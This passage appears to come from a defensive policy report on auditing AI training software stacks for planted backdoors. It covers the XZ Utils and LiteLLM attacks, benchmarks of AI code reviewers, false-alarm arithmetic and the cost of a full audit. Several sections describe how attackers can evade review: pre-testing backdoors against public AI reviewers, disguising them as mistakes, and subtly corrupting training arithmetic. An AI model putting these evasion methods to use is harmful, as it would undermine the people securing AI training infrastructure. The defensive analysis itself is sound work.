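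Keeping a flaw secret also protects less than it used to. Others rediscovered about 5.7 percent of privately held flaws each year, by one estimate from before the surge in AI bug-finding. That rate has probably risen now that many people search the same code with the same models. A rival that finds the flaw can use it against every system in the state's territory that doesn't have the private patch.

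## Can code review find a backdoor planted on purpose?

Code review can find many planted backdoors, but not reliably enough to rule them out. AI reviewers caught about nine in ten planted attacks in a test on source code, and the best models found about half in a test on compiled programs. False alarms matter as much as missed attacks because almost all packages are harmless. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless packages would raise about 115 false alarms across the 11,508 packages in the KTH stack. Two recent attacks also reached users through files that weren't in the public source code, so someone who read only the repository couldn't have seen them.

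### What the attacker gets to choose

Someone planting a backdoor can put it in the code that reviewers read least carefully, whereas programmers don't choose where their mistakes go. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 percent of the flaws in ordinary source files but only 10 percent of those in build scripts. If nine in ten accidental flaws are in source files and the rest are in build scripts, her recall, the share of flaws she finds, is 73 percent for accidental flaws. For backdoors placed in build scripts, it is only 10 percent. These inputs are assumptions, but the same problem affects any recall figure measured on accidental flaws, including the range of a fifth to two thirds for one careful AI review.

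The attacker can also make the backdoor look like a mistake. A reviewer who finds it may then fix it without asking how it got there, and the attacker can try again elsewhere. So when reviewers find a serious flaw in a sensitive component, they should look up who added it and what else that person contributed.

Attackers can also test a backdoor before submitting it, because many of the models and scanners that defenders use are sold publicly. *CyberDual* (2026), which pits AI attackers against AI code reviewers, points out that an attacker can test an automated reviewer many times with little effort. Testing a human maintainer is riskier, because each failed attempt may make her suspicious.

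A backdoor that steals passwords or lets a stranger in has to do something unusual for the program, such as run a command or contact an unknown server, and a person or a tool can look for that. Looking for such actions doesn't help against code that spoils a training run by getting a sum slightly wrong, so a good record of catching password-stealing malware is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice this kind of sabotage.

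### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most Linux systems. In 2024, a contributor who had spent more than two years working on the project put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

OpenSSH doesn't use the XZ library, liblzma, directly. But Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages a server's background programs, and systemd's library depends on liblzma. An auditor who listed only the dependencies in OpenSSH's own source code would have missed XZ.

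Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, explained in a message to a security mailing list that the attacker had split it between two places (Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The repository held most of the malicious code, disguised as compressed test files that no test in version 5.6.0 used. The release archives, which distributions download and build, had an extra line in a build script. That line started a series of commands that unpacked the code from the test files and added it to the library.

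The line that set off the XZ attack was not in the repository, so a reviewer could have read all the source code there without finding it. Anyone who built XZ straight from the repository would have had the disguised files but nothing to unpack them. The test files might have raised suspicion, but compression software has good reasons to include damaged and unreadable files among its tests.

Freund was investigating slow remote logins, not auditing XZ, and he wrote that he was not a security researcher. On a development version of Debian, the logins were using a lot of processor time, and valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, was reporting problems. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found the same code in the original release.

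Reading the code helped Freund only once he knew from these symptoms where to look. In version 5.6.1, the attacker had already tried to fix the memory errors. If the backdoor had been faster and more stable, the attack might have lasted much longer. When Freund found it, few distributions had included the affected versions, and most of those were test releases.

### LiteLLM

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 bypassed code review by taking over the publishing process. LiteLLM's automated build used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exposed an API token, a key that lets its holder publish new versions of a package.

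On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. LiteLLM's developers later checked the main code on GitHub and found nothing malicious, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords, and sent them to a server outside the company's control. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only when a program imported the affected file. Version 1.82.8 had an extra file, so installing the package was enough to run it (Willison (2026), *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

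LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. The download count supports PyPI's figure. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation had fetched a malicious version.

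People noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new processes until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro (2026), a security company. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the package contained a malicious file. AI review helped, but as with XZ, someone already had a reason to suspect a particular package.

| | XZ Utils | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
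| In the repository | Most of the backdoor, disguised as test files | Nothing malicious |
| Only in the release | The build-script line that activated it | All of the malware |
| How the attacker could publish | Trusted role in the project | Exposed publishing token |
| What gave it away | Slow logins and memory errors | Crashing machines |

Trivy's role shows that audit tools can add risk. Scanners and AI agents need access to a project's code, and attackers can compromise them like any other outside software. A project should run them on machines that hold no publishing keys or other valuable credentials.

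### Checking that the package matches the source

Reading a repository doesn't verify the package that a project installs. If the package ships as readable source, an auditor can verify it by downloading the published file and comparing everything in it with the commit it is supposed to come from. After the attack, LiteLLM's developers did this for 20 earlier releases on PyPI, and all of them matched.

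A program can do most of this work. The auditor still needs rules for separating expected extra files, such as generated headers, from unexpected ones, because about a third of the PyPI updates in Imtiaz and Williams's study had extra files. For a compiled package such as PyTorch, she has to rebuild it and compare the result with the published package, or install her own build.

PyPI recommends three other precautions:

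- **Lock files.** These record the exact version and cryptographic hash of each package, so the installer rejects any other file. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations simply fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions and escaped the attack.
- **Trusted Publishers.** A project's release system gets short-lived keys instead of a permanent token. It can also attach a signed record of where a release came from, which helps users notice one that bypassed the usual process.
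- **Cooldowns.** The installer refuses versions less than, for example, three days old. That would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, which lasted only hours. It wouldn't have stopped XZ, whose backdoor went unnoticed for weeks.

None of these precautions detects malicious code in the repository itself. If an attacker gets a backdoor accepted there, a faithful build will include it, with a matching hash and a valid signature.

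### Tests on source code

There is little data on how often reviewers find planted flaws. In a computer security class at Rice University, teams of students hid flaws in voting-machine software, then acted as regulators and inspected another team's version. They often, but not always, found the other team's flaws. The students had a reason to be suspicious, unlike an auditor reading an ordinary package.

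Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner studied the same problem by deliberately inserting a bug into voting software. Wagner later published a reconstruction and invited other programmers to find the bug, according to the blog Financial Cryptography (2013). An AI project could similarly ask a separate team to plant faults in an isolated copy of NCCL or vLLM. The faults should include small numerical errors.

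In *CyberDual*, AI agents planted attacks in real software projects, and three AI reviewers each examined the same set. A separate program then ran each attack against the code that remained after the review. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 caught 85 percent of the attacks, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 88 percent, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol caught 91 percent. The reviewers missed attacks when they didn't read the planted lines or didn't run the changed code, and the projects' own tests didn't help. An auditor should therefore log which lines an agent has read and which code it has run.

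These reviewers started from a code change, which gave them a rough idea of where to look. Someone auditing all of PyTorch for the first time has no such clue, so 91 percent is probably too optimistic for that audit.

A program can also look for backdoors by watching what software does. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe Lily, a tool that works in three steps:

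1. It runs the new version on a collection of earlier test inputs and records which types of system call (requests to the kernel) the program makes for each one.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, looking for an input that produces an unusual combination of system calls.
3. It runs the old version on that input. If the old version doesn't behave in the same way, Lily reports a possible backdoor and points to the changed lines involved.

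The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source projects and repeated each test 20 times.

| What Lily examined | Backdoored versions | Harmless versions | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commits | 13 | 432 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% |

Lily compares two versions, so it can't find a backdoor that was already in the older one. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest a separate one-off audit for that. They also reason that any meaningful backdoor has to make system calls, because a program needs them to affect anything outside itself. That is true of a backdoor that opens a login or steals a file, but a GPU library that returns a slightly wrong sum could make the same system calls as a correct one.

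### Tests on malicious packages

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. It tried five ways of writing the instructions and up to three settings for how much the answers vary. The models missed more than half of the malicious packages in only 1.6 percent of the combinations of model, instructions and setting. But in 51 percent of the combinations, more than half of the packages flagged were harmless.

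GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes with any of the instructions and settings, but the choice made a large difference for Qwen-3 Coder. With the same instructions, it had a perfect score at one setting and identified no malicious packages at another.

The packages were also short. The harmless ones had at most 260 lines, and half of the malicious packages in the full collection had 36 or fewer, while the average package in the KTH stack has about 27,000. Ryan and colleagues found that models had more trouble identifying the malicious behaviour in longer packages, so a model that spots a password stealer in 36 lines may miss one among thousands. The researchers recommend using language models to choose packages for people to check, not to decide what a package does.

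*One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a trial in more realistic conditions. Over 37 days, a detector set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent examined 91,949 PyPI packages. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alerts were correct. The trial doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the detector missed. According to PyPI, most malware arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. But an attacker who takes over an established package, as happened with LiteLLM, can hide a few malicious lines among thousands of legitimate ones.

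### Tests on compiled programs

An auditor without the source code for NVIDIA's closed libraries has to look for backdoors in machine code. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested AI agents on this task. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled the programs and removed the names that help a reader. The agents had disassemblers and decompilers, and in most tasks they had to locate the function containing the backdoor.

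Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the backdoor 49 percent of the time. The researchers hadn't tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could have spotted them fairly easily. On clean programs, the models falsely reported a problem 28 percent of the time.

Some failures occurred because the agent found the malicious code but misjudged it. One backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, took text from a network message and ran it as a command. Opus 4.6 located the function and the line that ran the command, but treated it as a normal feature of dnsmasq and never checked where the text came from. Instructing agents to trace the source of every command might prevent this particular mistake.

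*Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a later ranking by Quesma, the company behind the test, lists 33 tasks and 26 models. GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting found 46 percent of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49 percent but had a false-alarm rate of 17 percent. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do much better.

If a detector raises no false alarms in a small test, that doesn't prove its true false-alarm rate is close to zero. After a test on *n* clean programs with no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 10 percent for 30 programs. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1 percent, a test would need about 3,000 clean programs with no false alarms.

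### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

Suppose that five of the 11,508 packages Cesarano and Monperrus counted are malicious, and that a detector finds four of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise 119 alerts, 115 of them false, so only 3.4 percent would be correct. At three hours per alert, triage would take 357 hours. If the detector found all five malicious packages, 4.2 percent of its alerts would be correct.

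The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates. The highest rate is the average on clean programs in Quesma's first test. Lily's rate for whole releases is 4.3 percent, and 0.1 percent is the setting in the PyPI trial. The lowest rate is the limit Grabowski and his co-authors would expect a practical malware detector to stay under.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct | Triage hours |
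|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 3,221 | 0.1% | 9,675 |
| 4.3% | 495 | 0.8% | 1,497 |
| 1% | 115 | 3.4% | 357 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 25% | 48 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 97% | 12 |

A project could manage 357 hours of checking once, but packages keep changing. Assuming ten updates per package a year, a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 1,150 false alarms a year, which would take about 3,450 hours to check. Reviewers would also see roughly 29 false alarms for every correct one during the first scan. After weeks of checking harmless packages, they might dismiss a malicious one too.

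After all this work, one malicious package is still in the stack. If the detector has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each of the five malicious packages, it has only a 33 percent chance of catching all of them.

### How Helsing vets packages

Running several checks in sequence is one way to reduce false alarms. Helsing, a European defence company that develops military AI, explains how it does this in *AI-assisted vetting of software packages*. The company had found that popularity and similar measures were of little use for judging the small research packages common in AI, so it decided to examine the code.

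A small language model trained on malware samples scans every package first. If it flags a package as suspicious, a large model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro examines the package's files. If the large model also classifies the package as malicious, a security engineer makes the final decision, with help from an AI agent that researches the package's background and maintenance. The company sets both models to flag too much rather than too little and relies on the engineer to remove false alarms.

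Besides backdoors, Helsing looks for warning signs such as disguised code, data sent to unknown servers, homemade encryption and downloads from unverified sources. It also considers whether a package comes from a country with many hacker groups that target its industry, although an attacker can easily lie about the country.

This example applies such a sequence to the KTH stack, using assumed rates. The small model flags 90 percent of malicious packages and 5 percent of harmless ones, so the large model has to examine about 580 packages instead of 11,508. Of the packages it receives, the large model flags 90 percent of the malicious ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. If the two models' errors are independent, the engineer sees about 58 false alarms, and the models together catch 81 percent of the malicious packages, or about four of the five.

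The large model checks only the packages that the small one flags, so a better large model would reduce false alarms but wouldn't catch malicious packages that the small one missed. A model trained on malware samples may also do poorly on a backdoor that resembles an ordinary bug.

Helsing plans to train the small model on the decisions made at later stages. Those decisions cover only packages that the small model flagged, so it can't learn from them about the ones it missed. The company could correct this by sending the large model and the engineer a random sample of the packages that the small model didn't flag, which would also provide an estimate of the small model's recall.

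Helsing says the system has greatly reduced review times and has identified packages that collect usage data or download extra code. Its code examples are illustrations, not actual findings. The company's own account shows how a defence organisation can arrange the work, but it doesn't include recall or false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell how many malicious packages the system misses.

### Does imperfect review still deter attackers?

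Review can be useful even if it misses some backdoors, because each one it catches wastes the attacker's preparation. If review catches a share *r* of attempts, an attacker needs an average of 1/(1 − *r*) attempts per success. If each attempt takes two years to prepare, roughly as long as the XZ backdoor took, a success takes an average of four years of preparation when review catches 50 percent of attempts and 20 years when it catches 90 percent.

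A failed attempt can also expose the attacker, because investigators can search for everything else the same account contributed. A state that wants to deny involvement has reason to avoid that scrutiny. Kokkonis and colleagues considered five strategies for evading Lily and concluded that they take substantial effort, may not work and make discovery more likely.

An attacker with a copy of the reviewer can, with little effort, test versions of a backdoor in private and submit only one that passes. If the reviewer misses 9 percent of attacks and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs about 11 private attempts on average. The attacker doesn't have to repeat the two years spent earning trust for each attempt. AI may also shorten that period, since an agent can write useful contributions for several false identities at once.

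A project can make it harder for an attacker to test a backdoor in advance by keeping parts of its review secret, including its instructions, its choice of models and the tests it runs on its own cluster. It can also scan old code again whenever a better model appears, since an attacker can test a backdoor against the tools on sale today but not against those that will exist in two years. Rescanning helps most with code that stays in use for a long time. It helps less against someone sabotaging a training run, who may need the backdoor to stay hidden for only a few months.

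Better source review may also push attackers towards easier methods. The LiteLLM attackers used a stolen token to reach users without getting any code accepted into the project, and an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw without planting anything. A project should therefore set up package verification and control of its publishing keys before it pays for a deeper search of the source. These measures cost less, and without them an attacker can bypass the source review.

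## How many person-years and dollars would a full audit take?

Human reviewers would need about 1,960 person-years to read the broad stack carefully once. Reading it and checking the findings would cost roughly $570 million in total. AI systems could search the same code for a few million dollars, but people might then need 180 person-years to check the results, for a total of about $48 million. For the lean stack, the human audit would cost about $12 million and the AI-assisted audit about $1 million. All four totals rest partly on assumptions, the least certain of which is how many findings people would have to check.

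### The inputs

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broad stack | 392 million lines, 11,508 packages | Measured |
| Lean stack | 8.2 million lines, 205 projects and packages | Mostly assumed |
| Careful reading by one person | 200 lines an hour | Measured, but on programmers' own code |
| Careful work per person-year | 1,000 hours | Assumed |
| Cost of a person-year | $250,000 | Assumed |
| Findings by people | One per 25 hours | Measured in three professional audits |
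| Price of an AI search | $0.0066 a line | Derived from the AI Cyber Challenge |
| Findings by AI | 23 per 200,000 lines | Derived, with an assumed project size |
| Triage | 4 hours per finding | Assumed |
| Code that changes each year | 10 percent | Assumed |

A reviewer who reads carefully for four and a half hours a day, 220 days a year, does about 1,000 hours. The four hours of triage are one more than in the example at the start, to allow time for removing duplicates and writing a report. The $250,000 is meant to cover salary, equipment and overheads for a government or company employee.

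### Reading by people alone

Reading 392 million lines at 200 lines an hour takes 1.96 million hours, or 1,960 person-years. At 400 lines an hour, it would take 980 person-years. If two people read every line at the slower speed, it would take 3,920. Reading the lean stack once takes 41,000 hours, or 41 person-years.

An adversarial audit of the broad stack, with two readings at 100 lines an hour each, would take 7,840 person-years. Formal proof at seL4's original rate would take about 900,000 person-years.

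The layers below the lean stack contain another 46 million lines, which would take 231 person-years to read and raise the lean total from 41 to 272 person-years. Trimming the kernel to about 5 million lines cuts that total to 135. The same layers raise the broad total by at most 12 percent, and by less if the kernel and compilers are already among the 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured.

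At $250,000 a person-year, one reading of the broad stack would cost $490 million. Outside specialists would charge more. The audit of Unbound cost about $3,160 a day, or $695,000 for a working year of 220 days. At that rate, the reading alone would cost nearly $1.4 billion.

### Keeping up with new code

The code changes during the audit. PyTorch grows by about 20 percent a year, but ten typical updates change an average-sized package by only about 3 percent. If 10 percent of the broad stack changes each year, reviewers have 39 million new lines to read annually, which takes 196 person-years and costs $49 million. At the same rate of change, reviewing the lean stack's new lines takes about four person-years and costs $1 million annually.

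A small team might therefore never finish. If the code stood still, 500 reviewers would read the broad stack in just under four years. If a tenth of it changed each year, spread evenly over the code, they would need about five years, because they would have to reread code that changed after they reviewed it. For 250 reviewers, the same rate of change would raise the time from about eight years to 15. With 196 or fewer, rereading would eventually take up all their time before they got through the whole stack.

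### Is an audit on this scale impossible?

The US government has paid for a bigger search through code. Before 2000, many programs stored years as two digits and couldn't tell 2000 from 1900, so agencies had to search their software for dates. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), testimony from Congress's auditor, put the cost for 24 major agencies at $8.7 billion. The Defense Department alone expected to spend $3.66 billion. The $570 million for people to read the broad stack and check their findings is less than a tenth of the $8.7 billion, even before adjusting for inflation.

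The closest match for the reading itself is the Social Security Administration's task of checking 30 million lines of code. An agency official estimated that this would take 300 employee-years and cost 30 to 40 cents a line, according to Route Fifty's *Fixing code for turn of century will cost government big bucks* (1995). That is 100,000 lines per employee-year, half the speed assumed here, although the estimate may have included some repairs. At that speed, reading the broad stack would take 3,920 employee-years.

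Government Executive's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1996) reports that the agency had started seven years earlier and expected to finish by 1998, a total of about nine years for 30 million lines of code.

Other estimates from the period were much higher per line. The research organisation MITRE told the Defense Department it might have to spend up to $8.52 per line checked, according to FCW's *Year 2000 causes double trouble for feds* (1996). The consultancy Gartner used $8 a line for weapons systems and $1.10 for information systems, according to Route Fifty's *GAO: Army needs to improve its 2000 program* (1998). The people-only audit of the broad stack comes to about $1.45 a line in today's money, so the cost assumptions here may be too low. At MITRE's upper figure, the broad stack would cost $3.3 billion.

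GAO objected to the Gartner formula because the Army had used it for more than half of its systems instead of assessing them, and the two methods could produce very different estimates. The same criticism applies to any estimate that multiplies lines of code by a rate, including this one. The federal total was $2.3 billion in February 1997 and nearly quadrupled in a little over two years. If the audit of the broad stack exceeded its estimate by the same factor, it would cost more than $2 billion.

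A large state could still afford that. GAO reports that spending on the date problem rose from about $72 million in fiscal 1996 to more than $2.7 billion in fiscal 1998, so a government can expand this kind of work quickly once it considers the work urgent. In January 2000, a congressional subcommittee concluded that the money hadn't been wasted, according to Computerworld's *Congress: Fed Y2K Spending Was Justified* (2000). Witnesses at its hearing asked for a similar effort to protect government computers from attack.

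Qualified auditors are harder to find than money. The Social Security official called the date problem "an easy problem", and ordinary programmers could look for dates, but a security audit needs specialists. The 100 projects on the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund's list took only 10 or 11 person-years of professional auditing in total. Reading the lean stack once would take about four times that, and reading the broad stack once would take nearly 190 times.

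A state could get all this code read if it were willing to train a thousand or more reviewers and wait several years. Nobody could formally prove all of it correct, though, or hire enough experienced auditors to read the broad stack next year.

### What an AI search would cost

The price of an AI search depends on how hard the system looks.

| Basis for the price | Lean stack | Broad stack |
|---|---|---|
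| Codex with GPT-5.4, $5.38 per project | $1,100 | $62,000 |
| One reading at Mythos Preview's list price | $3,100 | $147,000 |
| RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5, $173 per project | $35,000 | $2.0 million |
| AI Cyber Challenge, $0.0066 per line | $55,000 | $2.6 million |
| AI Cyber Challenge, counting repeated code once, $0.037 per line | $307,000 | $14.7 million |
| 100 million tokens per project, $12,500 | $2.6 million | $144 million |

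The $2.6 million estimate comes from multiplying the cost per line in Carney's figures by the number of lines in the broad stack. It is about 18 times the price of one reading, partly because it covers seven competing systems and the computers they ran on. It is a reasonable middle estimate, but the $14.7 million estimate, which counts repeated code only once, is safer.

The prices per project for Codex and RepoAudit, a research tool, are averages from *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The study ran several AI tools on 24 open-source projects and modules, looking for eight types of flaw. Costs varied widely between projects, and running RepoAudit on one of them cost $1,248. A search for every type of flaw would cost more.

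The last row of the table follows an argument in a 2026 blog post. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues that defenders must use more tokens to find ways into a system than attackers will use to break in. Its example is a simulated attack on a company network, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. If the argument is right, an AI search for vulnerabilities has no natural end, because an attacker can always use more tokens.

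The post's price of $12,500 per attempt is probably too high. It equals $125 per million tokens, which is Mythos Preview's price for output, but most of the tokens agents use are input. If all the tokens were input, an attempt would cost $2,500 and searching the broad stack would cost $29 million. Defenders also benefit because one fix protects every machine that installs it, which the comparison leaves out.

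Cheaper models could lower all these costs. Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* reports that the security company AISLE found eight small models could spot a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens. At that price, the input for one reading of the broad stack would cost about $430. However, spotting one known flaw doesn't show that a small model could find unknown ones across thousands of packages.

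### Checking what the AI systems report

By May 2026, Anthropic's scan of open-source software had produced about 23 candidates per project. At the same rate, 11,508 packages would produce about 265,000 candidates. Checking them at four hours each would take people 1.06 million hours, or 1,060 person-years. Even if AI did all the reading, this audit would take more than half as much human work as having people read the code once.

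That figure is a stress test and is probably too high. Anthropic scanned major projects, and the flaws it has since published on its dashboard include some in Linux, LibreOffice and Wireshark, which each have millions of lines of code. Packages in the broad stack average only 27,000 lines, and most are smaller. Assuming the scanned projects averaged 200,000 lines, the same rate per line gives about 45,000 candidates for the broad stack, which would take 180 person-years to check.

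Li and colleagues' results suggest a similar range. In their 24 projects, Codex reported 44 possible flaws and Claude Code reported 131. At the same rates per project, 11,508 packages would yield between 21,000 and 63,000 possible flaws, although the tools looked for only a few types of flaw and a package is usually smaller than those projects.

Duplicates would lower the number further, since packages in a dependency tree often copy code from each other. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates.

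The count would be far higher if the system reported every kind of bug. In Paina and colleagues' study, the model with the best recall reported about seven findings per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the broad stack would produce 2.8 million findings. Checking them would take about 11,400 person-years, nearly six times as long as reading the code. An auditor worried that ordinary bugs might spoil a training run could have the system report them only in the code that does the calculations.

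### People, AI and both

In the combined audit in the next table, an AI searches the code at a cost of $0.0066 a line, and people check every finding. The AI-only audit consists of the search alone.

| Audit | Reading by people | Triage by people | Total person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, people only | 41 | 7 | 48 | $12 million |
| Lean, AI only | 0 | 0 | 0 | $55,000 |
| Lean, combined | 0 | 4 | 4 | $1.0 million |
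| Lean, combined, stress test | 0 | 19 | 19 | $4.8 million |
| Broad, people only | 1,960 | 314 | 2,274 | $570 million |
| Broad, AI only | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2.6 million |
| Broad, combined | 0 | 180 | 180 | $48 million |
| Broad, combined, stress test | 0 | 1,060 | 1,060 | $267 million |

These figures leave out managers, the engineers who run the AI systems, and repairs. The triage estimate in the people-only rows is probably somewhat too high, because the rate of one finding per 25 hours, taken from professional audits, already includes some time auditors spent confirming their findings.

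The AI-only price is low because it doesn't include having people check the list of about 45,000 suspected flaws. The project would have to rely on the model's judgement for any that don't cause a crash.

The combined audit costs less than a tenth as much as the people-only one, but no study shows whether it would find as many flaws.

Auditing new code each year would take about a tenth of the labor and money of the initial audit. For a combined audit of the broad stack, that is 18 person-years and just under $5 million a year. Searching the whole stack again with a better model would cost another $2.6 million, plus the cost of triaging what the older model missed.

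### Which inputs matter most

Each row of this table changes one input in the combined audit of the broad stack and keeps the others the same. The starting estimate is $48 million.

| Input | Low value | Total cost | High value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Lean | $1.0 million | Broad plus all lower layers | $53 million |
| Hours per finding | 25 minutes | $7 million | 16 hours | $183 million |
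| Number of findings | 21,000 | $24 million | 265,000 | $267 million |
| Price of the AI search | $62,000 | $45 million | $144 million | $189 million |
| Cost of a person-year | $150,000 | $30 million | $695,000 | $128 million |

The choice of stack makes the biggest difference, and the project controls it. The time per finding makes the next biggest. The 25-minute figure comes from Li and colleagues, who spent more than 150 hours inspecting 355 reports by hand. They were working out why tools had raised false alarms and didn't have to build working attacks, so their time is close to a minimum. The 16-hour figure allows two working days for a flaw that shows up only on a cluster.

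Using a cheaper model cuts the cost of the search from $2.6 million to $62,000, but that saves only about 5 percent of the total. Each false alarm takes four hours to dismiss, which costs $1,000 at $250 an hour, so 2,600 more false alarms from the cheaper model would more than cancel the saving.

The project could reduce the number of findings to check by telling the system to report only those it is sure of. Pellew and Raza (2026) argue against this in *RealVuln* because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, whereas one missed flaw can let an attacker in. They rank code scanners by a score that gives recall nine times as much weight as precision. Their own company's scanner ranks first on that score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first when the two are weighted equally. Their argument is reasonable for a project that expects attacks from a state, but only if it has enough people to check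 the extra alarms. Otherwise, it could start with findings rated high or critical, which were 27 percent of Anthropic's candidates in May.

### Auditing the most privileged code

A project could spend most of its reviewers' time on code that can affect everything else.

| Component | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel, trimmed for one type of server | 4.9 million |
| PyTorch, training library, Triton, NCCL and vLLM | 2.8 million |
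| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | 1.0 million |
| glibc | 1.0 million |
| containerd and runc | 0.3 million |
| Total | 10.0 million |

Only the PyTorch part of this total comes from a direct count, and that count is old. An adversarial audit of 10 million lines, with two readings, takes 200 person-years. Triage raises that to about 230 person-years and $58 million, a tenth of the cost of having people read the broad stack once. Adding the combined AI audit of the broad stack would bring the cost to about $106 million. People would then examine the most dangerous code closely, and all of the broad stack would get at least some scrutiny.

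The audit could also start with just NCCL and the container runtime, which together have about 550,000 lines by the same rough estimates. Reading them to the adversarial standard would take 11 person-years, about as much work as all the audits on the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund's list combined.

Two studies suggest that AI searches benefit from the same approach. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports that filtering code with static analysis before a language model reads it cuts costs by more than 96 percent. The system in *Antaeus*, which examines every function on a priority list, found roughly four times as many known vulnerabilities as agents that chose their own route through the code, at about $27 per vulnerability instead of $58. For a state project, the better coverage matters more than the savings, because tokens are a small part of the total cost. A filter that keeps only code exposed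 to outside input could also discard the arithmetic that a saboteur would want to change.

The main objection to concentrating on privileged code is that a small package can have as much power as a large one. A Python package imported by a training script normally runs with the same permissions as PyTorch, so a malicious text-formatting library could alter or copy the weights. Unless the project removes such packages or isolates them from the training process, it has to treat them as privileged too. Adding the lean stack's 200 other packages to the adversarial audit would take another 108 person-years of reading, and adding GCC and LLVM would take 200 person-years more.
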